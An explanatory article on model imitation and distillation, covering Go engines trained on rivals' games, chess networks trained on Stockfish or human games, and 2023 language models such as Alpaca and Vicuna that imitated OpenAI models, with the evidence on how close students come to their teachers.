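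That same month, Facebook released its final ELF network. Tian and colleagues put it about 150 Elo above the original, but Facebook's announcement gives it a 60% win rate against the original, which is only about 70 Elo. In March, users in *LZ's progression* matched it against Leela Zero with settings meant to give both engines about the same thinking time. Leela Zero's network #213 lost 18–19 and 12–14, and #214 lost 22–28, 11–15 and 26–51. ELF won all five matches, although most were too short to mean much by themselves. One user calculated that winning 15 games out of 26 is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 39% to 77%.

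Wu played thousands of games between versions of Leela Zero and ELF, letting each search 1,600 positions per move, and found that Leela Zero's last few networks had overtaken the final ELF by a wide margin. But those networks had 40 blocks, twice as many as ELF, so they needed about twice the computation to search the same number of positions. Wu warns that the comparison favours Leela Zero for this reason.

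The student therefore surpassed its teacher, but with a network twice as deep and after many more months of self-play. ELF's games may have sped this up, but they could not have been enough on their own, because training a network only to match ELF's choices does not push it to play better than ELF.

### Leela Master

Leela Master comes closer to pure imitation. A developer who goes by pangafu trained this family of networks on Leela Zero's self-play games mixed with games from other sources. *Leela Master Weight* (pangafu, 2018) gives the training recipes.

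| Series | Blocks × filters | Training games |
|---|---|---|
| G01–G03 | 15 × 192 | 90% Leela Zero, 10% human-style |
| G04–G08 | 15 × 192 | 80% Leela Zero, 20% human-style |
| G09–G13 | 15 × 192 | 70% Leela Zero, 30% human-style |
| GX | 15 × 192 | human-style share rising from 10% to 100% |
| E and W | 10 × 128 and 20 × 128 | 30% Leela Zero, 70% human-style |
| Z | 30 × 256 | samples from Leela Zero's last 3 million games |
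| B01–B03 | 30 × 256 | started from Z, then 80% Leela Zero, 20% human-style |
| OZ | 30 × 256 | more Leela Zero games for openings, more human games for endings |

The label "human-style" is loose, because the collection included games by AI programs as well as professional games and games from the online servers Tygem and Tom. Some of the AI programs' games came from CGOS, a server where engines play each other. A network with "80% human-style" training could therefore have learned from many engine games besides Leela Zero's.

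The README refers to the games as SGF files, the standard format for Go records. These files normally list the moves without the search's probabilities, so Leela Master probably had less to learn from in each position than Leela Zero did. But pangafu also links to Leela Zero's full training data, so Leela Master may have trained on the probabilities too.

The OZ series learned from both Leela Zero's games and human games. After comparing earlier networks, pangafu concluded that Leela Zero's games were better for learning openings and human games for endings, and mixed them accordingly. About 80% of the available games ended before move 200, so pangafu also sampled late positions more often. A later series, OX, went beyond imitation by starting from the last OZ network and adding reinforcement learning to improve its estimates of who was winning.

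According to their developer, pangafu, the GX networks kept almost the same strength as the human-style share rose, while their style changed frequently. pangafu also claimed that the E and W networks were as strong as Leela Zero networks of the same size. The README contains no match results to support these claims.

These results are surprising, given how quickly self-play overtook training on human games in DeepMind's experiment. The AI games in the mixture may explain part of this. Each GX network may also have continued from the one before, in which case a network trained mostly on human-style games would have kept some of what it had learned from Leela Zero.

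A user in *LZ's progression* independently tested GX89, which comes from the part of the series with 80% human-style games. The user enlarged several networks to play on a 25×25 board, a size none of them had trained on, and matched them against the 40-block Leela Zero #205. GX89 lost 13–27, a Leela Zero network of the same size lost 5–35, and the much larger final ELF lost 12–28.

This suggests that GX89 could compete with Leela Zero at equal size, but the test is too unusual to be conclusive. The engines ran without a GPU for 10 seconds per move. The method of enlarging the networks also had a large effect. When the user enlarged GX89 in two ways and played the versions against each other, one won 37–3. In these matches, Leela Zero #205 used the better method, while GX89 and the other challengers used the worse one. The fairest comparison is therefore between GX89 and the Leela Zero network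 of its own size, and it rests on 40 games each.

The Leela Master networks may have surpassed Leela Zero in handicap games, where White has to come back from a losing position. Leela Zero had trained only on even games. For the OZ networks, pangafu borrowed changes from Leela Zero's community that let a network take account of different amounts of compensation for White. In pangafu's tests, OZ18 gave GX37, an earlier Leela Master network, two to four extra stones and won seven of 11 games. But OZ18 searched at least 100,000 positions per move, while GX37 searched at most 12,500, so better training was only one of OZ18's advantages.

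None of this shows that a Leela Master network beat its source at normal Go. The source also kept improving, so even a student that had matched the Leela Zero of mid-2018 would have been far behind by the spring of 2019. GX still had 15 blocks when Leela Zero had 40.

### KataGo, which used no outside games

KataGo, a latecomer among Go engines, learned without games from humans or other engines. David Wu, who developed it at the trading firm Jane Street, started the network from random play. Its main run lasted 19 days on at most 28 GPUs and produced 4.2 million games. By the end it was stronger than ELF's final network.

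Wu ran three 400-game matches between KataGo and ELF on a single GPU. KataGo won 239 games when both engines searched 1,600 positions per move. It won 246 when both had about nine seconds per move, and 254 at 7.5 seconds, with ELF set to search faster. These scores correspond to a lead of 69 to 96 Elo for KataGo, give or take about 36.

KataGo's training run took about 1.4 GPU-years of computing, compared with about 74 for ELF. Wu had reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 50, whereas a follower who downloaded ELF's games would only have avoided repeating ELF's computation. By Wu's rough estimate, KataGo was also at least ten times as efficient as Leela Zero, even though Leela Zero benefited from ELF's games and Wu didn't count the computing used to generate them.

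Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. Besides the result, KataGo learned to predict who would own each point at the end and what the score would be. If Black loses because a group in the top left corner dies, the ownership targets mark the group's points as White's, so training can correct the network's predictions for that corner. In shorter test runs, training without these targets took 65% longer to reach the same strength.

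Another change dealt with a conflict in training the network's two outputs. Learning to choose moves requires deep searches, but learning to judge positions requires many finished games, and deep searches make games slow. KataGo searched deeply on only a quarter of its moves and trained only on those. It played the rest quickly to finish games sooner. Without this change, training took about 37% longer.

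Giving the network a summary of the whole board at several stages saved still more computation, since ordinary layers process only the area around each point. Wu also supplied some Go knowledge directly, including whether a stone could be captured in a ladder, the tactic that ELF never fully learned. Multiplying the savings from the six improvements Wu tested gives a factor of about nine. Wu thinks this understates their effect over a full run, and that differences in software and hardware explain some of the remaining gap to ELF.

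Wu still borrowed a lot from rival engines when building KataGo. The basic method came from AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, and the idea of predicting the opponent's reply came from an older Facebook engine, Darkforest. He also took a setting from SAI, another open reproduction of AlphaGo Zero, and used the published ELF and Leela Zero networks to measure KataGo's progress. A developer who is behind can copy a leader's methods and test against its system without training on its games.

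### Student size and training data

KataGo's own training run includes a simple form of imitation, in which a larger network learns from a smaller one. The run began with a six-block network and moved to 10, 15 and finally 20 blocks. Before each change, Wu trained the next size on the games that the smaller network was playing. When the larger network predicted those games as well as the smaller one did, it took over self-play and could continue to improve on its own games. This takes much less compute than starting with the largest network, because a small network can play the weak early games much faster.

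KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes a network, released in July 2024, that learned from a large number of human games to predict the moves of players of different ranks. A user can set it to imitate amateurs of a given rank or professionals in a particular year. At a weak rank, it should make the mistakes a weak player would make, which an engine trained for strength cannot do reliably. This makes it useful for teaching. If two mistakes lose the same number of points, a program can use the network to point out the one that players at the student's level normally avoid.

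Leela Zero's README also offers a network trained on human games for people who want a more human style, but warns that it is weaker. As in DeepMind's experiment, predicting professionals' moves and playing well were different skills for ELF. Its predictions stopped improving after less than 10% of its training, while the engine continued to get stronger.

Training on narrow data can also make a network a specialist. In 2023, the KataGo project released a network that had been trained for months only on 9×9 boards, including many positions that the main networks had misjudged. It is probably one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, even compared with newer ones, but according to the project, it will have lost the ability to evaluate other board sizes. Someone with access to the weights trained it further from KataGo's existing network, so it did not learn by imitating outputs alone.

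Two small networks by a developer called lionffen are strong for their size. The first, released in April 2025, has six blocks and 64 filters. According to an estimate on KataGo's site, it may match or beat many of the project's old 10-block networks in normal games when both search the same number of positions. Wu's formula for the computation a network needs multiplies the number of blocks by the square of the number of filters. This gives 24,576 for lionffen's network and 163,840 for a 10-block KataGo network with 128 filters, so lionffen's should need about a seventh of the computation per position.

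The second lionffen network, from September 2025, has 24 blocks with 64 filters each. It may compete with KataGo's old 15-block networks and the weaker 20-block ones, although it has fewer weights than the 10-block ones. The KataGo project does not say what games lionffen used to train either network. If they were KataGo's games, both networks would be good examples of small students that learned from a stronger teacher, but if they were self-play games, the gains came from better training.

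Some of the six-block network's weaknesses follow from its size. In the design that Wu describes, the first layer covers two points in each direction and every block adds two more. Six blocks therefore reach 14 points, but opposite edges of the board are 18 apart. The network can relate the two ends of a very long group only through its whole-board summaries. KataGo's site accordingly warns that the network may be unusually weak when the survival of large groups is at stake, even if it plays well otherwise.

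The 24-block network can use information from the whole board, but it may play badly when it is behind or in unfamiliar situations. KataGo's site attributes this to lionffen's apparent focus on winning matches against superhuman opponents, and advises against using the network for general game analysis. In a match, the network can often steer towards familiar positions, but an amateur's game may contain positions that no strong engine would reach.

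## Chess experiments that measure how close a student gets to its teacher

Researchers have trained chess networks only on another player's moves or judgements and then measured how well the networks play. The open Go projects lack these controlled measurements.

### A chess student that does not search

The free chess engine Stockfish is the strongest in the world and relies on a very fast search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of that strength transformers could learn to reproduce without searching. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models.

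The dataset contains about 530 million different positions from 10 million human games played on the chess server Lichess. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

The student learned to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move. In a game, it predicts the estimate for each legal move and plays the move with the highest prediction, without examining any replies. Ruoss and colleagues trained students of three sizes and entered them in a tournament with other engines, where each pair played 400 games. The other engines included DeepMind's AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same method.

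| Player | Searches? | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million weights | No | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million weights | No | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million weights | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
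| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | Yes | 2,935 | 100% |

The largest student was 412 Elo below its teacher, so it should score only about 9% against the teacher. The teacher was itself weaker than Stockfish can be, because it spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move, including hopeless ones. Stockfish was rated 224 Elo higher than the teacher when it could divide about the same total time freely among moves.

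The student looks much closer to its teacher, Stockfish, on the puzzles. An untrained network would solve almost none of them, so the student closed about 96% of the gap. But it failed 4.6% of the puzzles, 23 times Stockfish's 0.2%. Each player makes dozens of decisions in a chess game, and one failure can be enough to lose.

Memorisation can't explain the student's results, because only 1.33% of the puzzles started from a position in its training data. Larger students did better, but with diminishing returns. Going from 9 million to 136 million weights added 234 Elo, and roughly doubling the size again added 40.

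Adding search to the value network raised AlphaZero's rating by 478 Elo and Leela's by 440. The student's 412-point deficit is about the same size, which suggests that it had learned to evaluate positions well and mostly lacked search.

### Grandmaster strength against humans

On Lichess, the largest student earned a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2,895 in 174 games against humans. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. In 228 games against other programs, the same network earned a rating of only 2,299.

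Ruoss and colleagues suggest that part of the difference may come from the rating system, since humans and programs on Lichess rarely play each other and their ratings can drift apart. Humans also tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on and give the student more chances to go wrong. The third explanation is that programs punish tactical mistakes more reliably.

Strong human players who analysed the games found evidence for this last explanation. The student often sacrificed pieces to expose the enemy king, and its human opponents struggled to defend. Most of its losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder. In one, its bishop captured a pawn, and White won the bishop with a simple pawn advance. In another game, the student gave up a rook for a knight and rated its own position as better. Stockfish did not, and by the next move the student's evaluation matched Stockfish's,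 so looking one move further ahead would have revealed the problem.

The student also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Ruoss and colleagues had labelled every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, so the student's ratings did not distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it might switch between mating sequences without completing either. They therefore let Stockfish choose the move when the student rated all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish also evaluated the position as won. The student's Lichess ratings thus reflect a little help from Stockfish, its teacher. A separate weakness, unrelated to search, was that the student received only the current position as input, so it could not detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which makes the game a draw.

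The smallest student's rating against programs fell from 2,054 in standard chess to 1,539 in Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row. Its training positions all came from games with the normal setup. This weakness in unfamiliar positions is also what causes errors to compound.

### Copying moves and copying evaluations

Ruoss and colleagues also measured how much weaker a student is when it learns only from the teacher's moves, as it would from AlphaGo's published records. They trained three small students on labels from the same million games. One learned to predict Stockfish's preferred move, another the value of each position, and the third the value of each legal move. Compared with the student that learned only moves, the one that learned position values was 257 Elo stronger, and the one that learned the value of every legal move was 492 Elo stronger.

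Much of the last student's advantage came from having about 30 times as many labels. With 40 million labels each, the two students that learned values were about equally strong, but both were still more than 250 Elo stronger than the one that learned moves. Ruoss and colleagues think the chosen move contains less information, and suspect that training on the teacher's full probabilities for all moves would remove most of the difference.

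As with the Go networks, agreement with the teacher was a poor measure of strength. The move-copying student chose Stockfish's top move in 56.7% of test positions and the one that learned position values did so in 58.5%, yet their strength differed by more than 250 Elo.

The variety of positions mattered too. Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicates before training so that common openings would not dominate the data. When they restored the natural frequencies, a small student's puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%. A follower who collects a teacher's most common outputs could waste much of the data in the same way.

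### The reply from Leela's developers

The developers of Leela Chess Zero responded to DeepMind within the month with *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024). On 1,000 difficult Lichess puzzles, Leela's newest networks did significantly better than DeepMind's largest student, though neither used search. One of them, BT4, did better even when it used only its policy network instead of evaluating every legal move.

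The developers were testing their own networks, and they took DeepMind's scores from a chart rather than running its student on the same puzzles. But in DeepMind's later tournament, an older Leela value network also beat the student, by 119 Elo. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that Leela's transformers outperform theirs at a similar size while needing less computation. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports a small later test in which BT4's policy network beat a human rated above 2100 by 5–0.

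The networks differed in design as well as training, so this does not prove that self-play beats imitation. Leela's developers had spent years adapting their networks to chess, whereas DeepMind used a fairly standard transformer. AlphaZero's value network was also trained by self-play, and it was no stronger than DeepMind's smallest student, which had about a third as many weights. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, notes that DeepMind was trying to distil a search engine, not to build the strongest possible player.

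A further complication in treating Leela as the rival that learned without Stockfish's help is that Stockfish 16 had itself learned from Leela. The Stockfish team mentioned its continued use of Leela's data when announcing that version, so DeepMind's student was indirectly learning from Leela.

### Students that outplayed everyone in their training data

Human players make different mistakes, and a student can exploit this. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next character in written records of Lichess games. The networks had 50 million weights and were given neither a board nor the rules. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another up to 1,300, and a third up to 1,500.

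Zhang and colleagues measured each network's strength in 300 games against weakened versions of Stockfish. The first two networks reached a rating of about 1,500 when they almost always played their most probable move, so the first was about 450 points stronger than the best player it had learned from.

Suppose 100 players reach the same position. Forty find the best move, and the other 60 divide evenly among six different mistakes. A perfect imitator gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. If it picks moves at those rates, it goes wrong 60% of the time, just like the players. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, so the best move rises to

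0.4² / (0.4² + 6 × 0.1²) = 0.16 / 0.22 ≈ 73%

Near a temperature of zero, the imitator plays the best move every time, because it picks the most common move and the players who erred made different mistakes. If all 60 of them had made the same mistake, the imitator would have copied it every time and played worse than the average player.

The vote can also combine players with different strengths. If one player is perfect in openings and guesses in endgames, and another does the reverse, a student that copies both at low temperature can play both parts perfectly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature is necessary in their model, because at a temperature of 1 the student's expected result is the average of its teachers' results, which can't exceed the best teacher's.

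In actual games, a lower temperature helped most in a small number of positions. The network trained on players rated up to 1,000 chose Stockfish's top move 29.6% of the time at a temperature near zero and 22.6% at a temperature of 1. The lower temperature raised its chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions. Most of the improvement seems to have come from avoiding a few serious blunders.

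The third network, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were too uniform. Moves in common positions varied less in these games than in those of players rated up to 1,300, and varied most in the games of players rated up to 1,000. A weak player may play like a better one who makes random errors, but stronger players seem to share more of their errors, and voting can't remove shared errors.

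The evidence for this explanation is limited because it comes from comparing only three networks. The measure of variety also leaves out most of the middle game, where almost every position is unique. But the mechanism is well understood, and Zhang and colleagues also found the expected pattern in a simple artificial classification task, where students beat their teachers when the teachers' errors varied enough.

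### Stockfish's use of Leela's data

Stockfish began using a neural network to evaluate positions in August 2020. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network learned from evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. Ruoss and colleagues say these evaluations came from an older Stockfish that judged positions with hand-written rules. The network made Stockfish about 90 Elo stronger than it was with those rules.

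This student surpassed its source because it learned the results of a search and then did another search of its own. Suppose the old rules count a position as equal, but a search finds that White can win a pawn three moves later. The network learns to favour White in such positions without a search. When a new Stockfish search ends at that position, the network's evaluation already accounts for those three moves.

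Leela became Stockfish's next teacher on 14 June 2021, when Stockfish adopted a network trained on Leela's self-play data. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (2021) traces the data to Leela networks of different sizes. The data had an open licence. Leela Chess Zero's *The importance of open data* (2021) welcomed the change as the first concrete result of cooperation between the projects.

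The network in Stockfish 14 learned from billions of positions evaluated by Leela, mixed with billions evaluated by Stockfish. The Stockfish team called the ability to combine the two sets essential to its progress. Stockfish 14 won four times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. A pair is normally two games from the same opening with the colours reversed. But the team had also enlarged and redesigned the network and refined the search, so this result does not measure the value of Leela's data alone.

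Stockfish has used more of Leela's data since then. The Stockfish team again called this data essential for version 17, and version 18 made it easier to train on over 100 billion positions with Leela's evaluations. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates version 19 to September 2026. For that version, the team used a strong Leela network to re-evaluate hundreds of billions of training positions. The team reports a gain of up to 44 Elo over version 18, though it again made several other changes.

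Stockfish nevertheless beats Leela in major tournaments. By version 16, it was regularly winning them, usually with Leela as the other finalist. Leela runs a large network on a GPU and chooses carefully which positions to examine, while Stockfish runs a small network on ordinary processors and updates only the parts affected by each move. The Stockfish team reports speeds of over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware.

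Stockfish also saves time by abandoning bad moves early. Once it has found a move that keeps the game level, it can reject another move as soon as it finds one reply that wins a knight, without examining the other replies. With 30 legal moves per position, an exhaustive search of 500 million positions would reach just under six half-moves deep, where a half-move is one player's turn. Under ideal conditions, this pruning would extend the depth to about 11, and Stockfish has further shortcuts.

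A small network may suit Stockfish better than Leela's large one, even if it evaluates individual positions less accurately. Suppose a player can win a rook in eight half-moves. Leela's network might account for this in its evaluation of the current position, while Stockfish's does not. But if Stockfish searches those eight half-moves, its network only has to evaluate a position in which the rook has already been captured.

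### Is the teacher's level a ceiling?

Ruoss and colleagues think a student trained on an engine's labels is unlikely to become much stronger than the engine. Their own students fell well short of that limit. When they gave Stockfish ten times as long to produce each label, a small student solved 83.3% of the puzzles instead of 84.0%. A better teacher made no clear difference, so the student's size, its design or the amount of data probably held it back.

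The best teacher's rating is not a strict limit either, since the students that learned from weak humans exceeded it. They did so by playing good moves more consistently than any of those players had, not by discovering better chess. Zhang and colleagues stress that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts. A student also cannot average out an engine's mistake if the engine makes it every time the position comes up.

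Search gave Stockfish a more powerful way to get past the ceiling set by Leela's data. That data limited, at most, how well Stockfish's network could learn to judge a position, but Stockfish's strength also depends on how many positions it can examine. It can use the rules of chess to work out exactly which position each sequence of moves produces, without any data from Leela.

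## Alpaca, Vicuna and the Berkeley test of imitation

A chatbot doesn't win or lose games, so its strength can't be judged from results the way a chess student's can. In 2023, many developers trained language models on the answers of OpenAI's ChatGPT. These models looked almost as good as ChatGPT in some tests and hardly better than their own base models in others. They are now obsolete, but researchers tested them closely enough to distinguish what they had learned from what they only seemed to have learned.

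Most of the copies started from LLaMA, a family of base models with 7 to 65 billion weights that Meta had just released to researchers. LLaMA contained a lot of knowledge but was bad at following instructions, and imitation looked like a cheap way to fix that.

### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University turned the smallest LLaMA into an assistant, Alpaca, for less than $600. Their teacher was text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that anyone could query for a fee. They used a method called self-instruct, in which a language model writes the training examples. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by humans, showed some of these to text-davinci-003 in a prompt, and had it write more of the same kind. This gave them 52,000 different instructions with answers, for which OpenAI charged less than $500. Supervised fine-tuning then took three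 hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

The teacher therefore wrote most of the questions as well as the answers. If text-davinci-003 never generated a kind of task, Alpaca got no examples of it.

The claim that Alpaca behaved much like its teacher, text-davinci-003, came from a small test. The five student authors compared answers from the two models without knowing which was which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The margin of error for 179 comparisons is about seven percentage points either way. The instructions covered everyday tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, where a fluent answer is often good enough. Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the test was limited, and noted that Alpaca seemed to make things up more often than its teacher. For example, it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, which Dodoma replaced in 1974.

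A larger test gave a much worse result. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained a 7-billion-weight LLaMA on the same 52,000 examples and had GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, compare its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. Their model won only 21.4% of the comparisons, although 252 of the instructions came from the set that the Stanford students had used. GPT-4 tends to prefer longer answers, but this probably explains little of the result, because Alpaca had learned from text-davinci-003 to give short answers.

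Taori and colleagues allowed only non-commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms of use barred competing models.

### Vicuna and the 90% figure

Seventeen days after Alpaca, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) presented a model trained to imitate ChatGPT itself. LMSYS was a group of students and professors from Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities. They collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people shared their exchanges with ChatGPT, and fine-tuned the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on ChatGPT's replies.

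LMSYS didn't have to pay OpenAI for this data, because ChatGPT's users had already written the prompts and published the answers. A model could also learn more from these conversations than from Alpaca's examples, because real users had asked the questions and many conversations went on for several turns. In the version of the dataset that Wang and colleagues examined, replies averaged 358 tokens, compared with 65 in Alpaca's data.

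Training Vicuna took a day on eight GPUs, or about 190 GPU-hours, and cost about $300. LMSYS kept the price down by renting spare cloud capacity that the provider could take back at any time. The copy was also cheap because Meta had already trained the base model, which LMSYS lists at 135,000 GPU-hours, about 700 times as much computing.

LMSYS used GPT-4 to judge Vicuna. GPT-4 wrote 80 questions in eight categories, including role-play, estimation problems, coding and mathematics. For each question, it then received answers from two chatbots in a single prompt and scored both out of 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. Vicuna's scores totaled 638, which was 92% of ChatGPT's 693. The announcement's title gave this as 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisk leading to a note that the evaluation was "fun and non-scientific".

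LLaMA without any imitation training received 513 points when GPT-4 compared it with Vicuna, which is 74% of ChatGPT's 693. Scores also depended on the opponent, as Vicuna got 638 points against ChatGPT but 694 against LLaMA. Measured from LLaMA's 513, Vicuna closed 69% of the gap to ChatGPT by the lower score and just over 100% by the higher one.

Members of the same group later studied GPT-4's judging more carefully in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases where neither called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. But when GPT-4 compared two very similar answers, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and its inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The remedy is to run each comparison in both orders, a precaution that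 LMSYS's announcement doesn't mention.

GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics too. In a test with ten problems, each judged in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. It could solve some of these problems by itself, but the answers it was judging misled it. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, the failures dropped to three.

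Many readers believed the early claims. In *Imitation Models and the Open-Source LLM Revolution*, Wolfe recalls that researchers quickly came to believe open models would soon dominate. Wolfe quotes a text by Dylan Patel and Afzal Ahmad about Google and OpenAI having "no moat". According to that text, open-source developers were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion.

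### The Berkeley experiment

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (May 2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether such copies had really caught up. Most of these Berkeley researchers had recently built Koala, another imitation model based on LLaMA, and they write that the quality of their new models surprised them at first.

The Berkeley researchers trained the student models on ChatGPT answers that were already public: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from public Discord servers. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The base models were GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion.

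About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Wolfe's summary says that they rated the student's answers "better" 70% of the time, which is a much stronger claim. If the student won 30% of the comparisons, tied 40% and lost 30%, it would reach 70% by only matching ChatGPT. If it won 20%, tied 50% and lost 30%, it would still reach 70% despite losing more often than it won.

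The result was very different on four tests with fixed answers, where the 13-billion-weight student scored about the same as plain LLaMA or worse. Gudibande and colleagues first used MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), Natural Questions (short factual questions about topics covered by Wikipedia) and HumanEval (small programming tasks). The final version of the study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), added GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

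As the amount of imitation data grew, the crowd ratings soon levelled off and the benchmark scores stayed flat or fell. Gudibande and colleagues argue that ChatGPT had learned far more from its original training than LLaMA had, and that a little extra text could not make up the difference. LLaMA's training covered about a trillion tokens, some 6,700 times as many as the largest imitation dataset in the study.

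A larger base model improved both the ratings and the benchmark scores, in clear contrast to more imitation data, which left results flat. The comparison of base models is rough, because it involves only three models and the smallest, GPT-2, came from a different developer and an earlier generation. Gudibande and colleagues say they use size as a stand-in for the base model's quality, which also depends on its training data and design. They concluded that open-source developers would gain more by building better base models than by copying ChatGPT.

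A company whose lead comes from its base model is therefore at little risk from this kind of copying. A company that fine-tunes a widely available base model on private data is more exposed, because a rival can start from the same base model and imitate the fine-tuned model's outputs.

### Imitating one task

Copying a single skill worked much better. To make training data for Natural Questions, Gudibande and colleagues took ten question–answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set. They repeatedly showed ChatGPT five of them and asked for similar ones, until they had 6,000 new examples. For summarising, they collected ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 passages and tested the student models on news articles from a different dataset.

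The table compares these targeted students with those trained on the broad mixture of conversations. The summary score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The shares of the gap closed are calculated from the study's scores.

| Model | Natural Questions | Gap closed | News summaries | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 17 | – | 22.1 | – |
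| with broad imitation | 10 | −50% | 28.7 | 37% |
| with targeted imitation | 22 | 36% | 29.2 | 40% |
| LLaMA, 13 billion weights | 20 | – | 27.3 | – |
| with broad imitation | 15 | −45% | 30.7 | 27% |
| with targeted imitation | 27 | 64% | 33.6 | 50% |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | 39.9 | – |

On Natural Questions, the larger LLaMA started 11 points behind ChatGPT. Targeted imitation gained seven points, closing 64% of the gap, while broad imitation lost five points, widening it by 45%.

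On these two tasks, targeted imitation also raised scores more than using a larger base model did. The smaller LLaMA with targeted training scored 22 on Natural Questions and 29.2 on summaries, compared with 20 and 27.3 for the larger one without it. A follower who needs only one skill may therefore improve more by copying that skill than by nearly doubling the size of the model.

It is less clear that the targeted students learned new facts. Natural Questions requires an exact match with the expected answer. If that answer is "Frank Sinatra", a student that replies with a friendly sentence about him gets no credit. The 6,000 targeted examples had answers of only a few words, while the broad mixture taught a conversational style. The students also saw no example questions before the test that could have shown them what form of answer to give. The form of the answers could therefore explain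 some of the rise to 27 and the fall to 15. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that conversational training conflicts with what the benchmarks require.

Broad imitation closed 27% to 37% of the gap in summarisation, more than the "little to none" in the study's abstract. But a summariser needs little knowledge of its own because the article contains the facts, so the student mainly has to learn what a good summary looks like.

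### Style without knowledge

The Berkeley student models had learned to write like ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by giving a student and ChatGPT the same prompts and comparing their answers. As an upper limit, they compared two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. The last column again shows the share of the gap closed, here with 150 million tokens of imitation data.

| Measure of style | LLaMA | Student, 20M tokens | Student, 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer | Gap closed |
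|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Sounds authoritative, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

The student models learned the confident tone within the first 20 million tokens. More data then brought their layout closer to ChatGPT's but did not improve their factual knowledge comparably.

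Style is easier to copy than knowledge because the same few habits appear in almost every answer. A student model is trained on thousands of replies that open with an overview, continue with a numbered list and end with a summary, and it can use this pattern for any subject. A fact such as the capital of Tanzania may come up once or not at all, and learning it helps with very few questions. To acquire ChatGPT's knowledge by imitation, a student would need examples covering a large part of it.

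Gudibande and colleagues favour the view that a base model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge. If so, imitating a more knowledgeable teacher can do harm. Suppose the teacher names the actor who plays a minor character in a television series, and the student's base model lacks that information. The student may not learn the name, but it can learn to answer such questions confidently, and so invent an actor when a user asks about another series.

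In one example from the study, the prompt asks how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE. Both are reinforcement learning methods, but actor-critic methods add a "critic", a network that estimates how good a situation is. ChatGPT's explanation is mostly correct. The student's answer has the same structure and sounds just as confident, but it claims that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when REINFORCE has no critic. Gudibande and colleagues rate the student's whole answer as wrong.

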